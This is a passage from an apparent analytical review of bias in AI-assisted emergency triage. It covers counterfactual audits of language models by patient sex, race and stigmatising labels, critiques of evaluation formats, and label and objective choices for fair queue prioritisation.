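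Researchers therefore test these models from the outside, usually by changing one detail of a patient's record and checking whether the triage level changes. Such a test, like the Bordeaux audit of nurses, can reveal unequal treatment but can't show which level was right.

### Swapping the patient's sex

*EQUITRIAGE*, from May 2026, applied this kind of test to the patient's sex. Young and Matthews built 9,368 short patient descriptions from records of the Boston teaching hospital, each with an age, sex, complaint, vital signs, pain score, medicines and a made-up first name. For 9,346 of them, they wrote a second version that changed only the sex and first name. They ran the descriptions through five models with four prompts, for a total of 374,275 evaluations.

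The table shows results for the basic prompt and for the same prompt without the patient's name, sex and age. The last column, calculated from the published rates, is the share of pairs in which the woman got the less urgent level minus the share in which the man did.

| Model | Pairs with different levels | Same, with name, sex and age hidden | Women rated less urgent, per man rated less urgent | Net gap against women |
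|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 11.9% | 2.15 | 4.4 points |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.7% | 0.5% | 1.34 | 1.7 points |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 4.8% | 1.11 | 0.5 points |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 13.5% | 0.92 | −0.5 points |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 63.5% | 0.92 | −1.8 points |

The first column, with changes in 9.9% to 43.8% of pairs, probably overstates the effect of sex. Once the name, sex and age are removed, the two versions of a record should be identical, yet Nemotron still gave them different levels 63.5% of the time. Most of its disagreement therefore looks random, and the same may be true of DeepSeek and Mistral. Young and Matthews treat the higher figures as an effect of hiding those details. They checked repeatability only for Gemini, which gave the same level to 497 of the 499 records they ran twice.

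The direction of the changes is better evidence, because random disagreement should not skew toward either sex. By that measure, DeepSeek and Gemini undertriaged women relative to men, while Nemotron slightly undertriaged men relative to women. The ratios for GPT-4.1-Nano and Mistral were consistent with no skew.

In both models that disadvantaged women, the skew was strongest for chest pain. DeepSeek gave the less urgent level to the woman in 91 chest-pain pairs and to the man in 10. The 61-year-old with an ache in her upper abdomen would also be more likely than a matched man to get the less urgent level. For abdominal pain, the ratio was 2.4 for DeepSeek and 1.8 for Gemini, and for patients aged 45 to 64 it was 2.9 and 1.7.

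Gemini's skew grew with age, from 0.91 among patients under 45 to 2.13 among those 65 and over. By contrast, among patients hospitalized with heart attacks, the gap in death rates between women and men is widest for the young. An auditor who checked only the groups in which clinicians are known to make mistakes would have missed Gemini's skew among older patients.

Gemini often undertriaged patients whom nurses had placed at level 1, regardless of the patients' sex. Young and Matthews deliberately included many of these patients, who made up 16.8% of the sample, but Gemini gave level 1 to only 1.6%. It put 78% of the nurses' level 1 patients at level 2. This may be partly because a nurse can see a patient gasping for breath, while the model has only a few lines of text.

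### Hiding details, asking for fairness, asking for reasoning

Removing the name, sex and age nearly eliminated Gemini's changes and brought DeepSeek's ratio down to 1.00. Without those details, the two texts in each pair are identical, so they should produce no skew. The result confirms that the details caused the skew in these pairs, but removing them doesn't remove any bias already in the nurse's wording.

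It also loses information, because age matters in triage. Agreement with nurses, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, fell from 0.54 to 0.45 for DeepSeek and from 0.44 to 0.21 for Nemotron, but hardly changed for Gemini. In a follow-up test on DeepSeek, changing only the words for the patient's sex produced a ratio of 1.57, while changing only the name, to another of the same sex, produced 1.02. Removing only names would therefore have achieved very little at a hospital that used this model.

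A third prompt told the models to use only clinical severity and to treat identical presentations identically. Gemini's ratio improved from 1.34 to 1.10, and DeepSeek's barely changed. GPT-4.1-Nano got worse, giving different levels to 38.1% of pairs, mostly to the man's disadvantage. Its net gap went from 0.5 points against women to about 4 points against men.

Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered agreement with nurses in all five models. Four of them also changed their level in 47% to 64% of pairs, though this may be because longer answers vary more from run to run. Gemini put 93% of patients at level 1. Young and Matthews suggest that a model that has to list risk factors treats each one as a reason for urgency. Gemini's extreme result could also come from the scoring, for example if long answers hit the length limit and the program picked up a "1" from a numbered list. The experiment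 tested one reasoning prompt on five models that don't normally reason before answering, so it provides little evidence about models trained to do so.

### Calibrated by sex, unequal in pairs

Young and Matthews also compared hospital admission rates for women and men at each triage level the models assigned, counting transfers and deaths as admissions. DeepSeek's largest gap was 1.3 percentage points, tied for the smallest of the five models, even though it had the strongest skew against women.

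Both results can hold because the patients whose level depends on their sex are few and borderline. Suppose a model places 1,000 men and 1,000 women at level 2, and physicians admit 58% of each group. It places another 1,000 men and 1,000 women at level 3, and physicians admit 43% of each group. Another 90 men and 90 women have the same chest pain, and physicians admit half of them. The model places all 90 men at level 2 and all 90 women at level 3.

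| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Admission rate at level 2 | 57.3% | 58.0% |
| Admission rate at level 3 | 43.0% | 43.6% |

The model passes because the largest gap is 0.7 points and Young and Matthews had set 3 points as acceptable. But each of the 90 women has a lower priority than a man with the same condition.

The published check was also easier to pass than a check on real patients would be. It appears to count each record's single outcome under both the male and the female version, which would guarantee that the two groups were equally ill. A gap between them could then come only from records whose two versions received different triage levels.

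If physicians admit equally ill men and women at different rates, a model calibrated to real patients' admissions may have to give them different scores.

### Frequent visitors and psychiatric patients

Philip Jarrett, an emergency physician at UT Southwestern Medical Center in Dallas, led a study that comes closer to measuring real undertriage because it uses patients' later outcomes. According to UT Southwestern's announcement, *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (October 2026), the researchers took emergency records from Stanford and the Boston hospital. They paired patients who had seemed about equally ill on arrival, choosing pairs in which only one patient later deteriorated. They then asked three open-source language models, which the announcement does not name, which patient was more likely to get worse and which should have priority. With neutral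 clinical information, all three chose the right patient at rates well above chance.

The team then added one detail to the summary of the patient who went on to deteriorate. Alexander (2026) reports in *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first* that they ran 221,556 comparisons across 18 kinds of detail. Describing the patient as a frequent visitor moved the choice to the wrong patient in up to 9.4% of comparisons, and made choices worse to some degree in every model and at both hospitals. Mentioning a history of psychiatric emergencies moved the choice to the wrong patient in up to 9.5%.

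Stigmatising phrases also led to more undertriage than neutral ones in every pair, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. But some of the paired phrases differ in content as well as tone. One pair compares opioid use disorder on maintenance therapy with heroin injected the same day, which are different clinical situations. Even so, a lower priority for the second patient is hard to defend, because recent injecting adds risks of overdose and serious infection.

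If people who visit often deteriorate less often per visit, a model that gives lower priority to patients labeled as frequent visitors could be forecasting sensibly on average. Jarrett's test can't show whether they do, because the researchers attached the label only to people who did deteriorate. It does show that the label can outweigh clinical signs from which the model had already picked the right patient. Frequent visitors probably include many people with a heavy burden of chronic illness, whom Kaiser's nurses also undertriaged more often.

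Adding the patient's race, language or insurance status caused no consistent harm.

### Why other studies find demographic effects

That null result doesn't conflict with *EQUITRIAGE*, which changed the patient's sex, and it may not conflict with studies that find an effect of race. In *Disparity Laundering*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) swapped the race in 120 cases from the Boston hospital and tested models from five open families (Qwen3, Mistral, MedGemma, Phi-4 and Llama). The swap changed the triage level in 6.2% to 10.6% of readings, and the Black version was usually rated more urgent. Llama rated the Black version more urgent 99 times and the White version 11 times. For Phi-4, the counts were 63 and 26. If the word "Black" makes a model rate a patient as more urgent, a test that adds the word and looks for lost priority will find no harm.

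Wang and colleagues also had five copies of a model discuss each case before choosing a triage level, using four different discussion arrangements. The average gap had the same direction in all 20 combinations of model and arrangement. Instructing the model to be fair at the final step did not help, and neither did removing demographic words at that step, because the levels and test orders from earlier steps already reflected the patient's race. The gap shrank by 67% to 94% when the copies were given versions of the same patient that differed by race and each copy received all the others' answers.

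The choice of cases matters as much as the choice of detail. In *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage* (June 2026), Wong described a patient with two weeks of headache that painkillers don't relieve, blurred vision, morning nausea and spots before the eyes. These symptoms suggest raised pressure inside the skull. Wong changed only the patient's age and sex, and asked three models 30 times per version whether the patient should go to the emergency room, see a doctor or treat it at home. The table gives the share of answers that chose the emergency room.

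| Patient | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man, 25 | 23% | 97% | 67% |
| Woman, 25 | 0% | 7% | 7% |
| Man, 38 | 33% | 100% | 93% |
| Woman, 38 | 0% | 100% | 73% |
| Man or woman, 65 | 90% | 100% | 100% |

Wong attributes this to the models settling on a diagnosis first. Idiopathic intracranial hypertension, which is raised pressure with no tumour or other known cause, is five to nine times as common in women, mostly those of childbearing age. Doctors usually manage it outside hospital. For men, the models more often suggested a possible brain mass, which calls for an urgent scan.

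The explanation fits some of the results better than others. Gemini mentioned a mass for 87% of the 25-year-old women but sent none of them to the emergency room. Claude gave most 38-year-old women the milder diagnosis but sent all of them to the emergency room.

A different diagnosis for a young woman is reasonable here. Wong argues that the urgency should still be the same, because the condition can permanently damage sight. However, no clinicians judged the case, and many of the "see a doctor" answers for women also called for urgent evaluation. Thirty runs of one text show how consistently a model responds to that text, but not how it would respond to other patients.

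Wong picked a case in which the patient's sex suggests a particular disease, while *EQUITRIAGE* averaged over thousands of cases, in many of which it doesn't. This probably explains much of the difference between a gap of 90 points and one of 2 to 4. The chest-pain results suggest that there are other cases like Wong's whose large gaps don't show up in averages.

### Details that stand in for race or income

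A model that isn't given a patient's race may still respond to details that correlate with it. In January 2026 Zhang tested GPT-4o-mini, by then an old model, on 220 records from the Boston hospital. Zhang wrote 32 pairs of sentences, one favourable and one unfavourable, about topics such as insurance, housing and missed appointments, and added the sentences to the records one at a time. In some pairs the two sentences moved the triage level in opposite directions, but in others both moved it the same way, as though mentioning the topic was enough.

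The model treated arrival by ambulance as a sign of severity, and White patients in the records were more likely than equally urgent Black patients to come by ambulance. As an invented example, if 50% of White patients and 40% of Black patients come by ambulance, and a model moves up one in ten of those who do because of how they arrived, it moves up 5% of White patients and 4% of Black patients, even if the records never mention race. Zhang's evidence that the model treated ambulance arrival as a sign of severity is weak, because the ambulance sentence also said that the patient had been delayed in finding transport, and a delay could matter clinically.

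*Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (Aljohani, Ho and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test of children's triage with ten open models: three versions of Qwen2.5, four of MedGemma, two of GPT-OSS, and MedLLaMA2-7B. The prompt listed details to ignore, including race, insurance, housing, earlier emergency visits and how crowded the department was. Qwen2.5-7B still changed the triage level it assigned in 16% of comparisons when one such detail was added. The original records had no extra line of context, so some of these changes may come from the added text itself rather than its content. Neither larger models nor models trained on medical text were reliably more consistent.

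The steadiest model, with a rate of 5.3%, was a version of Qwen2.5-7B that the researchers had fine-tuned mostly on cases with triage levels assigned by nurses. Fine-tuning trains the model on triage labels, so it can learn the nurses' errors even if it ignores every added detail.

### ChatGPT Health and the multiple-choice question

ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026, advises members of the public. It can affect whether patients join a queue, though it doesn't rank them within one. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi et al., 2026) tested it on 9 to 11 January, when it apparently ran on a version of GPT-5-mini. The main test used 60 written scenarios, each in 16 variations, and physicians had agreed on the right level of urgency for each. ChatGPT Health undertriaged 52% of emergencies, and Mount Sinai announced in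 *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) that it had missed more than half.

That figure comes from 64 answers about just two patients. One was having a worsening asthma attack, and ChatGPT Health told that patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours in 28 of 32 answers. The other had diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, and got the same advice in 5 of 32 answers, all when the message included test results and vital signs. In a separate set of four textbook emergencies, such as stroke and meningitis, ChatGPT Health made no mistakes in 128 answers. Across all six emergencies, it undertriaged the patient in 17% of answers.

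Undertriage did not differ significantly by race or sex, but the test was too small to rule out large differences. Statements that played down the symptoms had a clearer effect, raising the share of shifted recommendations from 3.3% to 13.3% in cases on the border between two triage levels.

The multiple-choice format is the main target of a reply from March, Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026), in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*. The original prompt made ChatGPT Health choose one of four letters, use only the information in the message and ask no questions. Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 17 scenarios of their own. Accuracy rose from 63.6% with the exam-style prompt to 70.1% with messages like those a patient might write. For the asthma case, they also compared a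 choice of letters with an answer in free text:

| Model | Emergency care advised, choosing a letter | Emergency care advised, free text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | 25 of 25 each | 25 of 25 each |

The reply makes a good case that 52% is not a stable error rate, but its title is too strong. Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not test ChatGPT Health, which was unavailable in Australia. Two of the models they tested, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, also graded the free-text answers. Three in ten answers to the more natural messages were still wrong.

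The failures that occur when models answer with a letter may be more relevant to a hospital, because triage software, unlike a chatbot, has to reduce its answer to one level or one place in the queue. If a model recommends emergency care in words but then picks a lower level, the lower level determines how long the patient waits.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues also ran two of the models on the original study's asthma prompts, and the models' ranking reversed. GPT-5.2, which had chosen the right letter in 4 of 25 attempts, was now right in all 16. Claude Opus 4.6, which had been right every time, was now right in 7 of 16. If two descriptions of the same illness can reverse which model looks safer, one model's result is a poor guide to how another model, or its own successor, will perform. Developers have released newer models since these tests, and nobody can infer from the old results whom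 those models will undertriage.

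## Which objective specifications would keep priority tied to need?

Guerdan and colleagues separate several faults a label can have because each needs a different repair. The label may measure the wrong thing, as when cost stands in for illness, and the developer then needs a better label. Outcomes may be missing for patients nobody tested, so the developer needs to model who gets tested. Treatment may have changed the outcome before anyone recorded it, so even perfect records describe the wrong quantity.

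### A better label

A good label for emergency triage depends as little as possible on clinicians' habits, patients' insurance or bed availability. One candidate combines death, organ failure and time-critical treatment, such as clot-dissolving drugs for a stroke, within a fixed time after arrival. It should include these events wherever they happen, including at home or at another hospital.

Some existing labels come close to keeping priority tied to need. The label in *Performance of machine learning versus the national early warning score* is death in hospital or critical care within 24 hours of arrival, and critical interventions on an ordinary ward count as critical care. Counting them makes hospitals easier to compare because, as *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026) points out, a patient who goes to intensive care in one hospital may stay on a well-staffed ward in another.

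But the first of these studies covers only admitted patients. *Development and internal validation of triage-stage prediction models for short-term critical outcomes* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also leaves out people who went straight home. All 1,842 of its patients stayed for observation or hospital care. A triage nurse doesn't know who will stay, so a triage model has to work for everyone who arrives. A model built only on those who stayed has no data on patients whom physicians sent home by mistake. It will probably also overstate the risk of patients who look well, because its data include such patients only when a physician was worried enough to keep them.

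Hospitals can fill this gap by linking their records to death registers and to records of visits elsewhere. They then have to choose a time window. A 24-hour window ties the label to urgency but excludes a patient who dies of a heart attack two days after going home. A 30-day window includes that death, along with many that faster care could not have prevented.

The two parts of the combined label, treatments and deaths, also fail in different ways, and neither counts pain. Counting treatments captures the patient with a severe allergic reaction who gets adrenaline and goes home well, but it misses patients whose need for treatment no clinician recognised. Counting deaths doesn't depend on that recognition, but deaths are rare, and good care prevents many of them.

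*Beyond Acuity Accuracy* raises the further objection that a correct triage decision can precede a mild outcome. A patient with stroke-like symptoms should be seen quickly even if a scan later rules out a stroke. This is a good reason not to grade individual decisions by their outcomes. It matters less for training, because the model estimates how often such symptoms are caused by a stroke, and even a 20% chance justifies high priority.

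### Several predictions in place of one

A developer can predict each outcome separately and combine the results afterwards. *The Use of Machine Learning in Emergency Care Units*, a review, describes a model that did this with 52,037 children's records. Its AUC was 0.85 for critical care and 0.80 for hospitalisation, compared with 0.78 and 0.73 for conventional triage. Nobody tested it against a single combined score, so the gain may not come from separating the outcomes.

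The stronger argument for separate predictions is that they expose the weights. If pₖ is the predicted risk of outcome k and hₖ is how bad that outcome is, the combined score is

score = Σ pₖ × hₖ

A clinical committee can read, debate and change the weights hₖ without retraining. Merging the outcomes into one label before training would fix the weights inside the model. Adding the risks also avoids the weakness of TriageGO's separate cut-offs, which can give too low a priority to patients with moderate risks of two emergencies.

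The choice of weights can matter more than the choice of model. In *Multi-Target Multiplicity*, Watson-Daniels, Barocas and colleagues (2023) used the care-management data to count how many patients could gain or lose one of a fixed number of places. Switching between reasonable targets could move considerably more patients than switching between almost equally accurate models of one target, so a hospital that compares products only by accuracy overlooks the more important choice. Their method also calculates the smallest and largest share of places a group could receive under the options considered. A vendor could use the freedom to choose among those options to help a neglected group or to favour profitable patients.

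### Modelling who gets tested

Physicians don't test patients at random, so correcting the recorded rate of a disease requires estimating each patient's chance of being tested. If testing were random, dividing the recorded rate by the share of patients tested would recover the true rate.

Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, estimate the probability of illness in untested patients. They train one model to predict illness, using only tested patients, and another to predict who gets tested, using symptoms and group. They fill in each untested patient's missing label with the predicted probability of illness, then retrain the illness model on everyone. During retraining, the probability of illness multiplied by the probability of being tested must also fit the recorded diagnoses. They repeat the labeling and retraining until the predictions settle.

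In a simulation where physicians tested a quarter of patients, counting the untested as healthy gave a median AUC of 0.657, and the new method raised it to 0.787. Training only on the tested patients did slightly better on average, at 0.815, but its AUC fell to 0.623 in the worst scenario, compared with 0.768 for the new method. The new method's accuracy also varied less across groups.

Chang and Wiens then used data from 5,301 hospital patients, about 90% of whom had been tested for sepsis, and hid some of the results to imitate biased testing. The method reached an AUC of 0.620, close to the 0.633 of a model trained on all the results. So it recovered most of the performance lost to the missing labels, but its predictions were still poor.

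The method cannot learn about types of patients whom physicians never test. It also assumes that the record contains everything relevant to both the illness and the decision to test. But a physician may order a test because the patient looks grey and sweaty, which no field in the record captures.

Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, show how much such unrecorded information can harm a model's predictions. They trained three models on electrocardiograms (ECGs) from emergency patients who went on to have cardiac catheterisation, to predict whether physicians then reopened or bypassed an artery. The models' AUCs were 0.740 to 0.770 among patients who had catheterisation. Among patients who had neither catheterisation nor a stress test, the models ranked the risk of a major cardiac event within 30 days worse than chance, with AUCs of 0.381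 to 0.478.

Their explanation is that doctors catheterise a patient with a normal-looking ECG only if something else is alarming, such as a blood test or the patient's story. Among tested patients, a normal ECG can therefore be associated with serious disease, and the model learns to treat it as a warning. Among untested patients, the association disappears or reverses. The size of the drop is uncertain because the two AUC ranges are based on different outcomes, and not every cardiac event is a missed heart attack. But a change of outcome alone would not obviously push a useful model's AUC below 0.5.

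The choice of label made a large difference. Models trained on kinds of heart attack that show clearly on an ECG kept AUCs of 0.680 to 0.709, while one trained on unstable angina, which often leaves the ECG normal, scored 0.310. A developer should therefore prefer outcomes that the triage record could plausibly reveal, and test the model on patients nobody investigated.

*Domain constraints improve risk prediction when outcome data is missing* (Balachandar, Garg and Pierson, 2023) allows for information that the physician has and the record lacks. Too many explanations then fit the data, since the untested patients might all be ill or all be healthy. The model can narrow them down with either the true rate of the disease in the whole population or a characteristic that affects testing only through risk. In data on 54,746 younger British women, the model's estimates of breast cancer risk predicted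 later diagnoses. An emergency department rarely has the population rate, because no register records how many people with nausea are having a heart attack, but testing a random sample of these patients would provide an estimate.

### Predicting the benefit of earlier attention

In the 1990s, researchers trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could decide whom to admit. A neural network reached an AUC of 0.86. A simpler system trained on the same data learned the readable rule that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. Physicians knew this was because they often sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where aggressive treatment saved many of them. A hospital that followed this rule would have given these patients lower priority and withheld the care that had lowered their risk.

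Tal (2023), in *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare*, uses this case to argue that better labels are not enough. The deaths were counted correctly, but physicians wanted to know how likely each patient was to die if everyone got the same care, and the records could show only what happened under the care each patient received. Tal calls this gap target specification bias. More careful record-keeping cannot close it, because the missing outcomes never occurred and have to be inferred.

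For a queue, the counterfactual target is the harm caused by delay. A trial that randomly made sick patients wait would measure this harm but would be unethical. Variation in crowding offers a partial substitute, because similar patients who arrive on a quiet Tuesday and a busy one wait different lengths of time for reasons mostly unrelated to their illness. Comparing many such patients would give an estimate, though it could be biased because crowded departments may also give worse care after the wait.

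Until such estimates exist, a hospital can combine predicted risks with clinicians' judgement of how much harm a delay would do. Suppose one patient has a 5% chance of having a heart attack, and clinicians estimate that an hour's delay in treating a heart attack adds 2 percentage points to the risk of death. The expected harm is 0.1 points an hour. Another patient has a 60% chance of needing surgery for a broken hip, where an hour's delay adds perhaps 0.1 points, so the expected harm is 0.06 points an hour. The first patient is seen first, despite being far less likely to need major treatment.

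Researchers still haven't settled whether targeting by benefit works better than targeting by risk. *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (Sharma and Wilder, 2024) compared the two in five randomised trials, covering cash grants, job training, class sizes, acupuncture for headaches and liquorice for sore throats after surgery. With the data a real programme would have, targeting by estimated benefit was clearly better only in the class-size trial. Most of the other trials were too small, or recorded too little about each person, to predict who would benefit.

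They then let the benefit model partly see each person's outcome, to imitate a much better predictor. Targeting by benefit now did better than targeting by risk in all five trials, and usually still did when they biased the data. Where it did better, a policymaker would typically have had to value a high-risk person's welfare at least 4.5 times as much as a low-risk person's to prefer targeting by risk. But the advantage looks close to guaranteed, since the ranking used information from the same outcomes it was evaluated on. The results with realistic data are a better guide to what a hospital could achieve today.

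In *Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization*, a field study of 9,266 high-risk Medicaid patients in Washington State, Sheth, Anders and colleagues (2026) report a much larger advantage. One group of clinics kept calling patients in order of predicted emergency visits and hospital stays. The other switched to ranking patients by how much joining the programme was predicted to reduce such visits. The top thirds of the two rankings shared only 20.4% of patients. Ranking by benefit favoured people with new diagnoses, denied prescriptions or a recent loss of food security, while ranking by risk favoured those with many chronic conditions and heavy hospital use.

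After the switch, the benefit-ranked group had 92.4 fewer visits per 1,000 member-months than the comparison predicted, a fall of nearly half from an expected 187.5. The programme engaged only three in ten patients, however, and the estimate for those patients, 208.4 fewer visits, would account for a fall of only about 64 across the whole group. The rest could be due to chance or to some other change at those clinics. The clinics were not randomly assigned, and four of the five authors work for Waymark, the company that ran the programme and developed the benefit model.

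Benefit models can also be trained on a bad label. The one in this study treated fewer hospital visits as success. Someone who rarely gets care might visit the hospital more often once a nurse starts helping, and the model would count this as harm. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives a practical reason to keep prioritizing by risk, that benefits are hard to estimate, and a moral one, that many people think those at highest risk deserve help first.

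### Copying expert triage

Training on the triage levels that nurses assign, or coding the rules of a triage scale, avoids some of these problems. A nurse assigns the level from what is known at arrival, so later treatment can't distort it, and the nurse can take pain into account. Triage nurses follow structured protocols and do not try to reach a diagnosis, so *From Triage to Discharge* (2026) argues that triage software should follow the same kind of rules.

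But a model that copies nurses also copies their errors, and the training set can leave out some of the people those errors hurt. *Can LLMs Rank?*, for example, drops patients who left before being seen, some of whom had probably waited too long. The written record also depends on what the nurse thought to ask. *ELICITED* (2026) describes a benchmark that tests this questioning by having the model interview a simulated patient before it judges urgency.

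A better source of expert labels would be a panel of clinicians who read only what was known at arrival, without seeing the triage level the nurse assigned or the outcome. Such a panel is expensive, and its members can all miss the same things. Expert rules seem most useful as a safeguard for emergencies that barely show up in outcome data, such as severe allergic reactions and sickle cell crises. A hospital can give these patients high priority by rule, whatever the model predicts.

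### The costs of error

As with any alert threshold, high priority is worthwhile when a patient's risk p of needing it exceeds the break-even point set by the costs of undertriage (C_under) and overtriage (C_over):

p > C_over / (C_over + C_under)

If undertriage is 20 times as bad as overtriage, the risk cut-off is 1/21, or 4.8%. The ratio is a value judgement, and it varies with the decision. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues use a cut-off of 1.5% for diabetes screening, which implies that one missed case is as bad as about 66 unnecessary tests.

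The formula requires risk estimates that are calibrated to need. Missed diagnoses in a group can make these estimates too low, leaving its members below a cut-off they should pass. The formula also assumes that the harm from a mistake doesn't depend on how many other people are waiting, which is rarely true in a queue.

Suppose 15 people in a waiting room have risks above 4.8%, but only six rooms are free. The rooms go to the six people at highest risk, and the sixth person's risk is 12%. The working cut-off is now 12%, as though undertriage were only about seven times as bad as overtriage. Nobody's values have changed, but overtriage is more harmful because giving a room to someone who can wait now keeps out a person with a risk of nearly 12%. When every room is empty, overtriage does almost no harm, and everyone can go in.

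A fixed cut-off therefore suits decisions where there is some spare capacity, such as who gets an immediate ECG. For allocating rooms and clinicians, the order of the patients matters more. The cut-off is still useful to managers, because the nine people above it without a room show how far the department is from meeting its own standard.

### Constraints and what they cost

A hospital can require the system to find at least a minimum share of the critically ill patients in every group. Unless capacity is fixed, this never requires the system to miss more people in the better-served group, whereas requiring equal error rates can. In the diabetes data, a single risk cut-off of 1.5% missed 1.7% of White patients and under 0.1% of Asian patients, of those with diabetes. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues show that equal miss rates would require cut-offs of about 0.9% for White patients and 2.5% for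 Asian patients. Some low-risk White patients would then get pointless tests, and some Asian patients would miss tests they needed.

When capacity is fixed, lowering one group's cut-off pushes other patients back. The minimum sensitivity is also hard to check in small groups. If the system finds 28 of 40 critically ill patients, its true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 82%. A group whose illnesses go unrecorded can also meet the minimum easily, because the missed patients are never counted.

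A maximum wait protects people at the back of the queue. One way to build it in is to let priority grow with waiting time, and faster for urgent patients. If a level 2 patient gains 10 points a minute and a level 4 patient gains 1, a level 4 patient who has waited four hours goes ahead of a level 2 patient who arrived less than 24 minutes ago. Some hospitals would find that unacceptable and exempt the top levels. *Machine learning-based patient selection in an emergency department* (2022) uses simulation to compare a rule of this general type with a machine-learned alternative on waiting-time targets and total waiting. The gains from both shrank as consultation times became less predictable, and real consultation times vary a good deal.

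The third constraint lets the software raise a nurse's priority but not lower it, so no patient gets a less urgent level because their record has little in it or a label was biased. The drawback is overtriage. In the 2018 test of e-triage, the upgrades from level 3 equalled about 8% of all visits, and under this rule no downgrades would have offset them. The rule would also forbid much of what TriageGO did at Yale, where it mainly moved patients down to levels 4 and 5.

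The rule also doesn't fully protect patients whom the software overlooks. In a queue, moving one person up lengthens someone else's wait. If the software mostly raises people with long medical records, those with empty records fall behind even though their level hasn't changed. Nurses might also start to assign lower levels because they assume the software will correct them. Asking nurses to enter a level before they see the recommendation would make this easier to detect.

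### Which inputs to use

In *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023) prove that giving a model every available variable can make the model worse when the label is biased. Developers often do this on the theory that the model will ignore the useless variables. In the simplest case, a variable does harm if, among people who are alike on everything else in the model, it goes up with the label but down with the true outcome, or the reverse.

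In an invented example, an insured patient and an uninsured patient each have three recorded conditions. Doctors find three-quarters of insured people's conditions but only half of uninsured people's, so the insured patient probably has about four conditions and the uninsured patient about six. Next year, each condition will cost $2,000 in the insured patient and $1,000 in the uninsured one.

| | Insured | Uninsured |
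|---|---|---|
| Recorded conditions | 3 | 3 |
| Probable true conditions | 4 | 6 |
| Next year's cost | $8,000 | $6,000 |

A model that predicts cost from recorded conditions alone gives both patients the same score. Adding insurance data to the model makes the cost prediction more accurate and puts the healthier patient first.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tested the idea on synthetic records based on the care-management data. They trained one model to predict cost from 150 variables and another from the 128 that remained after they removed past spending and demographics. At every programme size, selecting patients with the smaller model enrolled more of those who turned out to have at least three chronic conditions, and more Black patients. They removed both kinds of variable together, so the comparison can't show which kind made the larger model do worse. They also prove that extra variables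 do help if the label differs from need only by random noise unrelated to the inputs.

This result bears on the dispute over using race in risk calculators. Manski (2022), in *Patient-centered appraisal of race-free clinical risk assessment*, argues that removing it would harm patients of every race, because better information about risk can only improve the best available decision. Critics such as Vyas, Eisenstein and Jones, whom Manski quotes, warn that race-adjusted tools may direct care towards White patients. A US kidney-disease task force also objected that race is a social category, not a biological one. Manski replies that a predictor needs only a statistical association with illness, whatever its cause.

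The diabetes data, whose labels include blood tests, support Manski. A model that did not use race would have left nearly 14% of Asian patients unscreened although they stood to benefit, and would have screened about 9% of White patients who did not.

However, the argument assumes that the predicted risks are accurate and that one patient's care doesn't affect another's. The first assumption can fail when the label is something like admission, and the second fails in a queue. Manski cites the *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, by Obermeyer and others, which advises developers to worry about the target and not the inputs, since a biased target gives biased results whatever the inputs. The target matters more, but the care-management test shows that inputs can make the results of a biased target noticeably better or worse.

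A reasonable policy is to include race as an input only after checking that it improves predictions for the groups concerned, using outcomes that don't depend on clinicians' decisions. The same check should apply to insurance, postcode, marital status and past spending. A small sample with reliable outcomes may be enough to test an input, even if it is far too small to train a model.

### A specification for an emergency queue

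The specification below is for software that supports a triage nurse in a general emergency department. A hospital could adopt it in stages, because estimates of the harm caused by delay can start as clinicians' judgements and be improved later.

| Part | Specification | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Expected harm from each further hour of waiting, counting death, lasting disability and severe pain | Judgement; evidence that delay harms patients supports it |
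| Labels | Separate models for death within 7 days and for organ support or listed time-critical treatment within 24 hours, at any hospital or at home | Evidence for counting patients sent home; judgement for the windows and the list |
| Population | Everyone who arrives, including those who leave unseen or have incomplete records | Evidence that leaving them out hides errors |
| Missing outcomes | Tests offered to a random sample of patients whom clinicians would not have tested, to correct the labels | Evidence that undertesting biases labels; judgement for the sample size |
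| Inputs | Age, sex, complaint, vital signs, diagnoses, medicines and recent intensive care; no insurance, marital status or past spending; race only if it passes the check above | Partly evidence; the policy on race is a judgement |
| Costs of error | Undertriage counts 20 times as much as overtriage, so the cut-off for level 2 is 4.8% | Judgement |
| Constraints | Triage rules for immediate danger and severe pain always apply; the software may raise a level but not lower it; sensitivity in each group is at least that of nurses alone; each level has a maximum wait | Judgement, with some evidence that wait limits save lives |
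| Queue rule | Levels in order, then expected harm of delay within a level; a separate fast track for quick cases | Judgement; the cμ rule supports using harm of delay |

Unlike the cμ rule, the queue rule leaves out treatment time so that a stream of quick cases can't keep a slower patient waiting indefinitely. The fast track recovers some of the lost efficiency if it has its own staff.

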